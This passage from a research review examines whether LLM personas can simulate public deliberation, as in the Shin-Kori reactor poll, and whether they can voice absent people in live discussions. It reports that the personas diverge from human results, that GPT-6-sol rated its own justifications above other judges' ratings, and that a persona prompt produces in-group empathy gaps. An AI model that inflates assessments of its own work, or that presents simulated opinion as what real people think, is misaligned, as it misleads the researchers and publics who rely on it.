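The average gap between each demographic group of personas and its human counterpart was 29 percentage points. The people were fairly evenly divided on most questions, while the personas were often nearly unanimous. Guessing 50% for every question would have missed the human results by only 9 points on average.

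The personas also failed to show which groups favour a policy more than others. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between pairs of groups, such as men and women. The personas matched the direction of the human difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. Small human differences can arise by chance, but the personas did no better where the human groups differed by more than 5 points, getting the direction right in 14 of 39 comparisons and wrong in 19.

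Four demographic facts reduced the average gap from 41 points to 30. Adding the life story did not reduce it further, but it greatly changed the answers to individual questions. Support for renewable technology fell from 76% to 12%, when the human figure was 51%. A researcher who saw such large changes might assume that the extra detail had made the personas more realistic.

The two-option format did not cause the mismatch either. The average gap was slightly larger when the personas received the original questionnaires, which had five to nine options per question. In that format, personas with the same traits also gave much more similar answers than people did. On three environmental questions, two people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same first and second options 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two personas matched on those traits. Five other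 models were 23 to 31 points from the human results, and none matched the direction of group differences in more than half of the comparisons.

### The sealed monologue

For the second condition, Jang and colleagues put the personas into "rooms" of six, with three agents on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything said so far. The agents each chose a side in a private survey before the debate and after each round.

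In the debates, agents gave reasons, replied to one another and often changed sides. The even split became a clear majority on six of the seven questions that had enough personas on both sides. The researchers then reran the debates as monologues, in which each agent spoke the same number of times but could read only its own earlier statements. The table shows how many of the six agents ended on the first position. The last two columns give the survey percentages above as numbers out of six for comparison.

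| Policy choice | Debate | Sealed monologue | All personas in the survey | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over growth | 5.70 | 5.70 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Enforcement over voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Adaptation over energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Renewables over recycling | 1.50 | 1.45 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Childcare over curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
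| Tax benefits over cash | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Home loans over reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

The rooms moved nearly as far in the same direction when the agents were cut off from one another. If the agents had persuaded one another, the rooms should then have stayed near three against three. In the debate about family benefits, for instance, three supporters of tax benefits appeared to give way to the arguments for cash, but they also moved toward cash when they never saw an argument for it from anyone else.

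A second control tested whether repeating the survey alone would change the answers. Agents that answered it again without speaking changed 16% of their answers, but the rooms stayed near an even split. Writing statements therefore seems to move the agents, even without an audience.

The starting split was artificial on some questions, which makes the movement less surprising. Only about 13 of the 640 personas (2%) preferred reserved housing, so the researchers had to reuse the same few to fill half of each room. A persona that gives an unusual answer once is likely to give a more typical one next time. However, debates and monologues still ended at nearly the same place on average when Jang and colleagues excluded questions with fewer than 30 personas on the minority side.

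Other agents can influence individual rooms even when the averages are similar, because a push towards the first position in one room can cancel out a push away from it in another. Individual rooms differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue, by 0.32 agents on average. The excess was 1.2 agents on the question about law enforcement, the only one on which GPT-6-sol's personas were closely divided. With a sixth model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, the average outcome did differ measurably between debates and monologues. Discussion may therefore matter more when the model has no strong preference.

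The rooms' starting positions also made little difference. On six of the seven questions, rooms ended close together whether they began unanimous for one position, unanimous for the other or evenly split. This resembles the drift towards the model's own leaning that Taubenfeld and colleagues observed, but the table suggests that the relevant leaning here is how the model answers when it plays Koreans, which can differ greatly from how it answers by default. With no persona, GPT-6-sol almost always chose energy transition and renewable technology, yet its rooms moved the opposite way on both questions, towards what most of its Korean personas had said in the survey. The persona answers don't predict every result, however. GPT-4.1-mini's rooms on housing ended far from both its persona answers and its default answers.

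Researchers who study problems with correct answers have adopted similar controls. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) asks each agent again without showing it its peers' answers, to separate the peers' influence from changes that would have happened anyway. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that on difficult arithmetic problems, the small model Ministral-3-8B got 48.3% right when agents revised their work alone and 20.7% when they debated, so the other agents clearly had a harmful effect.

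Batra and Thukral (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found a sign that debate and solitary reflection change answers differently. They made the model choose an answer before it wrote its reasons. On one of their three models, in cases where the final answer changed, this early choice already matched it 65.4% of the time in debate but only 22.3% in reflection. This suggests that reading other agents' contributions can change an answer immediately, whereas an agent on its own changes its answer mostly while writing.

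### One line that stops the movement

In the debates above, Jang and colleagues did not remind the agents which side they had chosen in the survey. They also ran versions with an extra line in the first-round prompt, such as "You support the 'environmental protection first' side." Across six models, 40% to 50% of agents changed sides without this line and 0% to 27% with it. For GPT-6-sol, the share fell from about half to almost none. Having the agent argue for its side in an opening statement reduced switching about as much.

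An agent's own statements seem to keep it from changing sides. In a follow-up with GPT-6-sol, every agent argued for an assigned side and none changed sides. When the researchers hid the agent's own statements before the private survey, 47% of agents changed sides. Hiding the statements of another agent on the same side had no such effect. Jang and colleagues do not know whether the model is trying to be consistent, persuading itself by repeating reasons, or treating the reminder of its statements as an instruction.

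The same personas with the same initial opinions will therefore simulate a stubborn public if the designer includes the line and an open-minded one if the designer omits it. Neither version shows persuasion, because the agents hardly change their opinions with the line and change them without hearing anyone when it is omitted.

### Good scores without persuasion

Researchers who study deliberation often grade transcripts with the Discourse Quality Index. Jang and colleagues used three of its measures: how well a speaker justifies a position, whether they appeal to the common good, and how respectful they are. They added reciprocity, which is whether a speaker responds to a specific point someone else made. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the debates, and the table gives the average of their scores.

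| GPT-6-sol rooms | Agents changing sides | Justification (0–3) | Common good (0–2) | Respect (0–2) | Reciprocity (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position left unstated | 47% | 1.94 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Position restated or argued at the start | 0% | 1.98 | 1.24 | 1.95 | 0.96 |

Rooms in which no agent changed its mind scored much higher than the others on respect, and as high on everything else except appeals to the common good. In a separate comparison, sealed monologues scored slightly higher than debates on justification, appeals to the common good and respect.

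The scores did not reveal the problem because the judges graded how each statement read, without testing whether it changed later answers. A sentence that begins "You are right that the cost matters" earns credit for respect and reciprocity whether or not that point affects the speaker's vote. Reciprocity rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.94 in the third, so the agents increasingly took up each other's points. To find out whether those points affected the agents' answers, a researcher has to remove them and see whether the answers change.

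The scores are also an uncertain measure of quality. Two of the researchers graded a sample of the same statements, and their agreement on justification was only 0.19, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-6-sol rated its own justifications at 2.75, while the two other models rated them at 1.95, so Jang and colleagues excluded it as a judge.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

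The strongest test used a real deliberative poll, held in 2017, on whether South Korea should finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised to halt them but agreed to follow the participants' recommendation. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, the organisers surveyed 20,000 people, drew 500 from those willing to take part, and ended with 471 participants. Over about a month, the participants received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures. They then met for three days of expert presentations, question sessions and four one-hour discussions in groups of nine or ten.

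In the final vote, 59.5% favoured finishing the reactors. Jung (2017) reports in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* that 53.2% also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power. Isozaki (2018) infers in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* that participants chose to finish the reactors as a practical step because the country could not switch to renewable energy at once.

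Jang and colleagues sampled 498 real records from the first survey to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age, and built an agent from each. Each persona contained the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage who favored resuming construction among those who chose a side. For the last column, the researchers told each agent which side its human original had chosen in the first survey.

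| | Before information | After information | After debate | After sealed monologue | After debate, told original's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
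| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The agents' initial support for halting construction ranged from 29% to 89%. After the debate, a majority of agents favored halting it under all six models, the opposite of the real poll's recommendation. Sealed monologues also produced a majority for halting every time, and their results differed from those of the debates by at most 9 percentage points.

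A match at one stage did not carry over to the next. Claude Haiku 5.5 started within sampling error of the panel but finished 22 points too low. GPT-6-luna and Qwen came close to the panel after reading the summaries, but only because their support for resuming was falling while the panel's was rising. A researcher who checked either model only at that stage would have trusted it, but both then diverged from the panel.

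The agents were better at ordering groups by support than they had been on the eight policy questions. Where real groups differed by more than 5 points, the models correctly identified the more supportive one in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. These personas included party affiliation, which the earlier ones did not, and that may have helped. Even so, the models' estimates for individual groups were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

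Telling the agents their originals' first answers produced a narrow majority for resuming in five of the six models, mostly because the agents adopted the answer in their prompt. Among agents that had disagreed with their originals after reading the summaries, 88% to 100% ended on their original's side. Predicting no change from the first survey's 57.0% would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the best of these simulations missed it by 5.4.

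### What a flat result hides

The real panel's share barely changed during the three-day meeting, going from 59.3% to 59.2%, but this share leaves out undecided people. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, report that about 130 participants were undecided before the meeting and about 13 afterwards. Applying the published shares to those numbers gives a rough picture:

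| | Resume | Halt | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 202 | 139 | 130 |
| After the meeting | 271 | 187 | 13 |

If nobody who had already chosen a side switched, about 69 of the newly decided chose to resume and 48 chose to halt. That is 59% for resuming, almost the same as among those who had decided earlier. The overall percentage could therefore stay stable even though a quarter of the participants made up their minds during the meeting.

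Jang and colleagues also gave their agents an undecided option. In the first survey, 35.8% of the panel were undecided, compared with 11% to 67% of the agents, depending on the model. After deliberation, 3.3% of the panel and 0% to 27% of the agents were undecided. The number of undecided agents fell in every model, but 13% to 29% of the agents' answers would still have had to change to match the panel's final three-way split.

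### Who made the argument?

Jang and colleagues next tested how much an argument's supposed source matters. They showed each Shin-Kori agent a statement opposing its current position and changed only the label in front of the statement. The table gives the percentage of agents that switched to the side the statement supported.

| Model | Agent's own last turn | No source | Expert | Another participant |
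|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93 | 75 | 34 | 18 |
| GPT-6-luna | 92 | 91 | 76 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91 | 43 | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81 | 36 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 85 | 42 | 16 | 11 |

Every model followed the statement most often when it was labeled as the agent's own. For five of the six, it had the least effect when it was labeled as coming from a fellow participant, the usual source of arguments in a discussion. Batra and Thukral likewise found that identical text had a substantially different influence when they attributed it to the agent itself.

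The results help explain both earlier findings. An agent that gives so much weight to its own words can change its answer in a monologue, where it reads only those words, and will keep its position once it has argued for a side. People may also trust experts more than strangers and try to be consistent, so the ranking of sources is not unrealistic in itself. But no people took this test, and most seem unlikely to reverse their view because someone handed them the opposite argument and told them it was their own.

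### Memory of the real outcome

All six models correctly gave the real poll's outcome when Jang and colleagues asked for it without a persona, so recall of that outcome might have affected the simulation. The researchers therefore repeated the simulation with a fictional name for the plant and no date. No model's result was more than 2 points closer to the real one than before, and three were further away, so recall of the outcome doesn't explain the mismatch.

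If anything, recognising the case may have made some simulations look better than they were. Before reading any information, 51% of Claude Haiku 5.5's agents supported resuming when the prompt used the plant's real name, but only 34% did when it used a fictional one. For GPT-6-luna, the figures were 70% and 43%. The rest of the prompt was almost the same, so part of Claude Haiku's good starting estimate may have come from associations with the real plant, not from the respondents' records. After the debate, support under the fictional name was about 20% for both models.

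### How far the comparison reaches

Five facts are a thin description of a person, and richer records might produce better starting opinions. The simulated session left out even more. The agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and spoke three times, without presentations, experts or moderators. A failure to match the panel therefore means that this simulation did not reproduce the effect of the whole event, but it does not reveal which missing part was responsible.

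The organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the agents who changed their minds match the participants who did. According to Jung, the head of the commission said that many participants in their 20s and 30s had changed their views. A simulation could match the final total even if the agents who changed their views came from a different group.

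The real poll did not isolate the effect of discussion either. According to Participedia, participants complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people to be heard. They also read, watched and listened to a great deal outside their groups. Kim and Yim (2018) argue in *Compensation to Local Residents* that the last presentation before the final survey strongly influenced some answers. The panel's opinions may therefore also have depended less on conversation than the format suggests. A human version of the sealed monologue, in which some participants studied the same materials and wrote down their thoughts without meeting anyone, would show how much people in this setting persuade one another.

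A single poll with a stable majority is also a narrow benchmark. Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform* reports that in a 2023 Korean poll on electoral reform, support for electing more members of parliament by proportional representation rose from 27% to 70%. Agents that never changed their opinions would have matched Shin-Kori's final share fairly well but missed the 2023 result badly.

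The choice of question also shapes the benchmark. *Democratic innovations as a party tool* (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021) points out that the government asked only about the two reactors, not about nuclear power as a whole, and rejected anti-nuclear groups' requests to improve representation by including young people and residents near nuclear plants. A simulation that matched this panel perfectly would reflect those decisions.

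### Arguments without opinion estimates

Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated deliberation may be more useful for finding arguments than for predicting opinion. The number of distinct reasons each agent had given rose from an average of 2.3 in the first statement to 4.1 by the end, and about three quarters of agents gave reasons for both sides. Rooms where nobody changed sides produced about as many reasons, and more of their agents argued both sides, so a simulation can produce a wide range of arguments without showing persuasion.

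The researchers did not test this use, because their human data recorded opinions but not reasons. Counting distinct reasons cannot show whether real people hold them or which important ones are missing. The Shin-Kori poll suggests a way to test this. According to Kim and Yim, participants raised concerns about local residents, companies and land 189 times in the final survey's open questions. Many wanted compensation or safety measures for residents, which the official materials had given little attention. Neither of the agents' summaries mentions relocating residents or compensating them for harm to their health. If the agents raised these concerns anyway, that would be evidence that they can identify something participants cared about and the organisers had largely missed.

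### Training a representative for each person

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues had more success with a narrower task in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025). They used records from an experiment with the Habermas Machine, the mediator that drafts group statements. Participants in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five, each wrote an opinion on a question, read a draft statement, wrote a critique and received a revision. The records covered 1,662 such rounds and 2,290 people.

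The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (adjustable values), to write a participant's critique from the question, the participant's opinion and the draft. They tested the models on people and questions not in the training data. In one example about a wealth tax, the real participant accepted some tax but worried that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad. The larger model made the same point, while the smaller one only praised the draft.

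Jarrett and colleagues define a good representative by the group's outcome. A representative does not need to copy a person's spelling or style, but a small error in a critique can matter a great deal if it changes what the group decides. In simplified form, their measure is

discrepancy = |expected payoff with the real people − expected payoff with their representatives|

where the payoff is how strongly a participant would agree with the final statement. In principle, the comparison should cover the worst case across all relevant decision procedures. The experiment used one procedure, and a separate model estimated the payoffs.

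Replacing one participant's critique, or everyone's, with critiques from models without fine-tuning significantly lowered the estimated payoffs. Critiques from fine-tuned models lowered them little or not at all. Replacing everyone's critiques gives better evidence than replacing one. The mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques, so a representative could misstate a lone dissenter's objection without affecting the result.

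These representatives had two large advantages over the Shin-Kori agents. They received what the person had just written on the same question, while the Shin-Kori agents had only five background facts, and they had trained on many examples of people doing the same task. Peer influence was also not a problem, because participants responded only to the draft and never saw one another's opinions or critiques. The study shows that a model can supply one missing step for someone whose opinion is already known, but not that it can supply the opinion or predict how the person would react to other people's arguments. Jarrett and colleagues add that people should judge the representatives themselves in future work, and that they built the representatives for simulation, not to replace people in real decisions.

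Judging a simulation by its outcome can also be misleading, as the Shin-Kori results show. When Jang and colleagues gave each agent the first answers of the person it represented, five of six models reached the panel's actual recommendation. By the decision alone, those runs would count as successes, but most of the agents had done little more than repeat the answers they were given.

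## Personas that speak for absent people in live discussions

A persona can bring an argument into a real discussion without predicting how that discussion will end. Many discussions could use such a persona because nobody in them holds an opposing view. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), volunteers discussed American policies in groups of three. Nobody held an opposing view in 52.8% of the groups discussing federal funding for public broadcasting, compared with 16.8% of those discussing police use of live facial recognition.

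Few researchers have used personas to speak for absent people in live discussions. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) tested AI agents in a four-day discussion among undergraduates, but lists agents for underrepresented views as a next step. Researchers who have tried this usually ask whether participants' empathy increased, though "empathy" can mean several different things.

### Three things called empathy

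Suppose a council plans to close a street to cars, and a shopkeeper there fears losing customers.

| Sense of empathy | Invented example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting someone's feelings | A councillor guesses that the shopkeeper is more anxious than angry. | Ask the shopkeeper. |
| Sharing someone's feelings | The councillor feels anxious on the shopkeeper's behalf. | Ask the councillor. |
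| Displaying empathy | A chatbot replies, "That must be a worrying time for you." | Rate the reply. |

Psychologists often use "perspective-taking" or "cognitive empathy" for the effort to see things from another person's position, and "affective empathy" for shared feeling. A good prediction is a sign that perspective-taking worked. Research on language models does not always use these terms in the same way. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) use "affective" for recognising a user's emotion and "cognitive" for writing a suitable reply. They gave four models the same emotional experiences with 315 different descriptions of the user. On both measures, all four models scored lowest when the description placed the user in a Confucian culture. The models named the emotion correctly only 12% to 18% of the time, but they could answer with any word, so some answers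 marked wrong were probably near-synonyms.

In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured displays of empathy by separately scoring whether a reply acknowledges an emotion, interprets the person's situation and invites them to say more. When the researchers altered the internal calculations of three models to make them ask more questions, the replies acknowledged emotions slightly less. Adding a persona to the prompt also changed the scores, so a warm reply is poor evidence that a model has understood the person.

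### Stronger feelings for one's own group

A persona's identity can also affect how strongly a model thinks other people feel. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, took 6,050 short accounts of emotional events, such as receiving job rejections. They told a model to answer as a member of one group, attributed the event to a member of the same group or another, and asked how intense the emotion was, usually from 0 to 100. Only the two identities changed, and the researchers summarised the results as

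gap = (mean for same-group pairs − mean for different-group pairs) / standard deviation across pairs

With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the simplest prompt, the gap for race and ethnicity was 1.73 standard deviations. One standard deviation was 15.37 points, so the model rated the same experience about 27 points more intense when both people belonged to the same group. Stricter instructions to stay in character widened the gap for nationality from 2.40 to as much as 3.78.

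The result depended heavily on the model. The gap, averaged over prompts and types of group, was 2.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.20 for Qwen2 7B, 0.77 for Mistral 7B and 0.13 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four. For religion, the largest model's gap reversed under five of seven prompts. Each gap is measured relative to the spread of that model's own predictions, so a gap of 1.20 may amount to only a few points if the predictions hardly vary. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

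The study shows that a persona can distort a model's estimate of other people's feelings. For example, a simulated shopkeeper might understate how much traffic distresses residents of the same street. The study does not show how real members of these groups feel about one another. Psychologists have found that people tend to empathise more with their own group, but Hou and colleagues did not ask any people to rate these accounts, so they could not check whether the models' gaps are as large as people's. A gap also does not show whether the model overrates feelings within a group or underrates those outside it. The lowest rating in the nationality test came from a Palestinian persona judging an Israeli's emotions. This probably reflects what the model learned from writing about the conflict, and it is not a measurement of Palestinians. The researchers say that language models do not empathise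 and that predicting the intensity of emotions is only a proxy for empathy.

### From a transcript to a small-business owner

In *The Empty Chair*, Suyash Fulay and Deb Roy of MIT tested their transcript-based tool with 19 undergraduates at a three-day assembly on campus sustainability. The delegates had volunteered and were already committed to environmental action. No university staff or local business owners took part.

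The tool sends three prompts to GPT-4o:

1. **Find who is missing.** From the transcript, the model invents three absent people, each with a life story, occupation, income and political leaning. At least one must have little interest in sustainability. The prompt suggests looking among other members of the university and people in the surrounding area, so the designers still influence who appears.
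2. **Write a reaction.** The model describes what one of these people agrees with, disagrees with and finds missing from the discussion, in about 150 words each. The instructions warn against being too polite.
3. **Write a question.** The model turns the reaction into a question for one of the experts due to answer the assembly's questions.

The delegates used the tool in four small groups. For half an hour they drafted questions for the experts while the tool transcribed their conversation. The facilitators then showed them the personas, and each group chose one, read its objections and discussed whether to act on them.

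Several personas, including one called Tony, owned small businesses. In an example from Fulay and Roy, a business persona objects that enthusiastic students can overlook economic realities, and asks how the university could work with local firms. One delegate defended Tony by saying that "he can't afford to care about it in that regard". The tool suggested asking how the university could help small businesses become more sustainable without adding to their costs. One group's final list included a question about affordable measures for smaller institutions and the immediate effects on small businesses. Another group asked how the university's policies would affect nearby small businesses and how the university and those businesses could work together.

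The similar wording is good evidence that the personas influenced the final questions, although no group worked without the tool, so we don't know what the students would have asked anyway. The concern also became milder, changing from a demand for no extra costs to a question about affordability. Most of the suggested questions did not make the final lists. Delegates found many of them too general or redundant, partly because the designers instructed the model in the third prompt to keep questions "relatively general".

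The delegates liked the activity. On what was presumably a seven-point scale, they gave it 6.16 for sparking discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness. The generated questions received 5.42. Their reported empathy also increased between a survey before the assembly and another shortly after the activity:

| Survey item | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy for people with different views on sustainability | 5.47 | 6.11 | +0.63 |
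| Empathy for people who disagree with the delegate | 4.84 | 5.53 | +0.68 |
| Ability to hear, understand and respect opposing arguments | 5.37 | 6.00 | +0.63 |
| Belief that people who do not prioritise sustainability cause harm | 5.32 | 4.89 | −0.42 |

With 19 people, a rise of 0.63 is a net gain of 12 points, equivalent to 12 delegates each moving up one step while the rest stayed the same. The tool may account for little of this rise. The delegates had spent much of the day in other discussions before using it, and they said that talking with one another had changed their views too. They may also have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. If similar groups without the tool had gained 0.50, the tool's contribution to the first item would be only 0.13. The study had no control group, so the tool's actual contribution is unknown. Fulay and Roy acknowledge this and suggest a controlled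 comparison with ordinary role-play.

They also did not ask any business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them well. One delegate wanted to hear from a business owner because the persona seemed to represent "people like my mom", and could have called her to check the persona's concerns.

Delegates disagreed about whether the tool needed personas. Some said the life stories made the concerns feel real. One delegate would have preferred a tool that just raised missing points, and worried that personas could become a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people.

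### An agent compared with a document

In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) compared a conversational agent with a written document based on the same material. They first had three Chinese students in Japan introduce themselves, discuss how Chinese and Japanese students could live together in a dormitory, and write a plan. They then put all of this material into the prompt of Gemini 3 Pro. The resulting agent, also called GroupEnvoy, spoke for the three students in Japanese. The researchers told it to disagree with proposals that conflicted with the students' views, and to say when it was inferring something the students had not discussed.

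Seventeen Japanese students then worked on the same task in six small groups. Each group drafted a plan, spent 30 minutes either chatting with GroupEnvoy or reading and discussing the document, and revised its plan. The table shows three of the eight measures, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | GroupEnvoy (9 students) | Document (8 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | 2.54 → 4.06 | 3.81 → 4.63 |
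| Affective empathy | 5.19 → 5.41 | 4.96 → 5.38 |
| Anxiety about contact with Chinese students | 5.30 → 4.13 | 4.40 → 4.06 |

With the two conditions combined, seven of the eight measures improved significantly over the session, but none improved significantly more in one condition than in the other. Hata and colleagues suggest that the study may have been too small to confirm GroupEnvoy's larger effects on perspective-taking and anxiety. That is possible, but the students who used GroupEnvoy also started with much lower perspective-taking and higher anxiety. People with unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to the average the second time, so some of the larger change could have happened without the agent. At the end, the document readers still scored higher on perspective-taking, and the two groups' anxiety was almost equal.

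Interviews revealed a possible disadvantage of the agent. Three of its nine users left perspective-taking to it, and one recalled "thinking that GroupEnvoy would handle that for me". Three others began by imagining the Chinese students' position but gradually concentrated on reaching agreement. Only three described sustained perspective-taking, compared with six of the eight document readers. The participants' numbering suggests that each of the three patterns among GroupEnvoy's users came from a single discussion group, so the nine accounts are closer to three independent observations than nine.

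Participants also seem to have focused on different things in the two formats. GroupEnvoy's users mostly empathised with the Chinese students' views of Japanese people. The document readers thought more about the difficulty of making friends or living in a dormitory, and found it easier to picture the students as individuals. Hata and colleagues suggest that a future agent should ask users what they think the absent group would say before giving its own answer.

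Two of the three Chinese students reviewed all 30 of GroupEnvoy's replies, a check that *The Empty Chair* lacked. One accepted 29 and the other 28 as something the group had said or would agree with. The errors included mixed-up biographical details and content with no basis in the discussion. This is good evidence that the agent represented these students fairly, but they are only three people, and a review of individual replies could miss an important concern that the agent never mentioned. The check also did not test whether the Japanese students came away with an accurate understanding.

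### Real voices and predicted opinions

For *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer talk with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should prefer domestic applicants to foreign ones. A user of the platform drafts a policy on one of these topics. GPT-4.1 then predicts from each transcript how strongly that interviewee would support it, and the screen shows the 90 people arranged from 0% to 100% support. Clicking on a person plays 60 to 90 seconds of their recorded interview, which the model selected to explain its prediction. The user can revise the policy and see how the predicted support changes.

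The predictions matched the interviewees' earlier answers on two policies 82% of the time. As with digital twins, this figure means little without a baseline, such as the accuracy of guessing the most common answer for everyone. The interviews also covered both topics directly, so the model could sometimes find the answer in the transcript. The researchers did not test whether the platform can predict reactions to new policies, which is its main purpose.

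In a randomised experiment, 44 students used either the full platform or a version that showed only the distribution of predicted support. Students with the full version rated their understanding of other people at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72 for the others. This was the only one of five self-reported measures that differed significantly. Their policy statements also acknowledged opposing views more often, averaging 0.59 compared with 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

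The second result is more convincing because it is based on what the students wrote. But the comparison group received no explanations, so the experiment shows the value of hearing people's reasons, not whether it matters how they are presented. A written list of the same reasons might have worked as well.

Both groups ended with predicted support of roughly 70% to 75%, even though one had engaged much more with opposing views. The researchers had offered a $50 bonus for the proposals with the most support. One student without access to the explanations admitted to "trying to convolute the statement" to raise the score. A platform meant to teach people to find consensus should not reward vague wording as much as real compromise.

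Using real voices also creates a risk that an invented persona does not. Listeners hear a real person apparently giving reasons for or against a policy that person has never seen. If the prediction is wrong, the recording makes the mistake more believable. Ravi and colleagues leave it to future work to ask the interviewees how well the platform represents them.

### When the participant plays the refugee

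The largest experiments on empathy used a different method, in which the participant speaks as the absent person. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, ran three preregistered experiments with 1,358 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions:

- a role-play about fleeing one's country
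- a conversation encouraging empathy with refugees
- an interview about the participant's own views
- a conversation correcting false beliefs about refugees
- a neutral chat about cats and dogs
- a short factual flyer

In the role-play, the model guided the participant through leaving home, travelling, crossing a border, waiting, receiving help and starting again. At each stage it asked what the participant thought, felt or would do. Its instructions were to remain a facilitator and never play the refugee, so the experiments tested imagination guided by a language model rather than a simulated refugee.

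The first experiment, in the United Kingdom, and the second, in Kenya, measured attitudes before and after the conversation. The third, also in the United Kingdom, measured them after the conversation and again two weeks later, but not before it, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The table shows the effect of the role-play relative to the neutral chat, in percentage points. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

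| Experiment | Concern and responsibility for refugees | Support for pro-refugee policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. United Kingdom (554 people) | 9.7* | 5.7* |
| 2. Kenya (250 people) | 12.6* | 6.0* |
| 3. United Kingdom (554 people), immediately | 7.7* | 7.6 |
| 3. United Kingdom, two weeks later | 5.9 | 9.6 |

The empathy conversation had smaller effects in the first two experiments and no significant effect in the third. Correcting false beliefs had a significant effect in Kenya but not in the United Kingdom. In the first two experiments, the role-play increased concern by 7.5 and 8.4 points more than the flyer, although its advantage on policies was not significant. These results are much stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparison in *The Empty Chair*, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed for other reasons. The role-play lasted longer than the neutral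 chat, but its effect on concern remained when the researchers adjusted for the time participants spent. It is less certain whether the effects last, because the estimates after two weeks were still positive but too imprecise to rule out chance.

None of the conversations significantly changed participants' general perceptions of refugees, such as whether they are a burden or more to blame for crime than other groups. Participants did become more concerned about refugees and more willing to support them. That may be enough for an organisation campaigning for refugee aid, but it isn't evidence that participants learned what refugees' lives are like. Volunteers who had worked with refugees helped develop the prompts, but the researchers don't report any check by refugees.

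### Does more empathy mean better understanding?

None of these studies tested whether participants became better at predicting what the absent people think or feel. In the GroupEnvoy study, Japanese students reported on a perspective-taking questionnaire whether they believed they understood how Chinese students see the world. Someone might confidently believe this after meeting only a vivid caricature.

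Researchers could test how a persona affects delegates' understanding of the people it represents by asking those people directly. For example, they could ask 100 business owners near a campus to rate, from 0 to 100, how much three possible effects of a sustainability plan worry them. Student delegates would guess the average ratings before and after meeting a persona that talks mostly about energy bills.

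| Concern | Owners' average | Delegates' guess before | Delegates' guess after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher energy bills | 45 | 50 | 85 |
| Road closures during building work | 80 | 45 | 40 |
| Fewer student customers | 70 | 55 | 50 |
| Average error | – | 18 | 33 |

In this invented example, the delegates could feel much more empathy for the owners but understand the owners' concerns less well. Delegates should also estimate how many owners hold each concern, because a persona could improve their guess about the typical owner but also convince them that all owners think alike.

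An experiment could randomly assign discussion groups to a persona, a plain list of the same points, or statements from real owners. Comparing the persona with the real statements would show how much is lost by using a simulation. The researchers would need many more groups than the four in *The Empty Chair*.

Delegates could also write the owners' case in their own words. Owners who don't know which groups had met a persona would then judge whether they recognise the case as theirs and what it leaves out. Chinese students reviewed GroupEnvoy's replies, and this would extend that kind of review to what the participants understood. The researchers should also measure respect for the owners, because a persona could reduce it. Some delegates in *The Empty Chair* objected to personas that seemed too self-interested, and a real owner might later face resentment caused by an inaccurate persona.

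*Agora* would be the easiest of these systems to check, because each prediction is about a real person who has already been interviewed. The researchers could send interviewees several of the students' revised policies, ask how much they support each one, and play them the recordings the platform selected as their reasons.

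## Identity groups and whether simulation may replace participation

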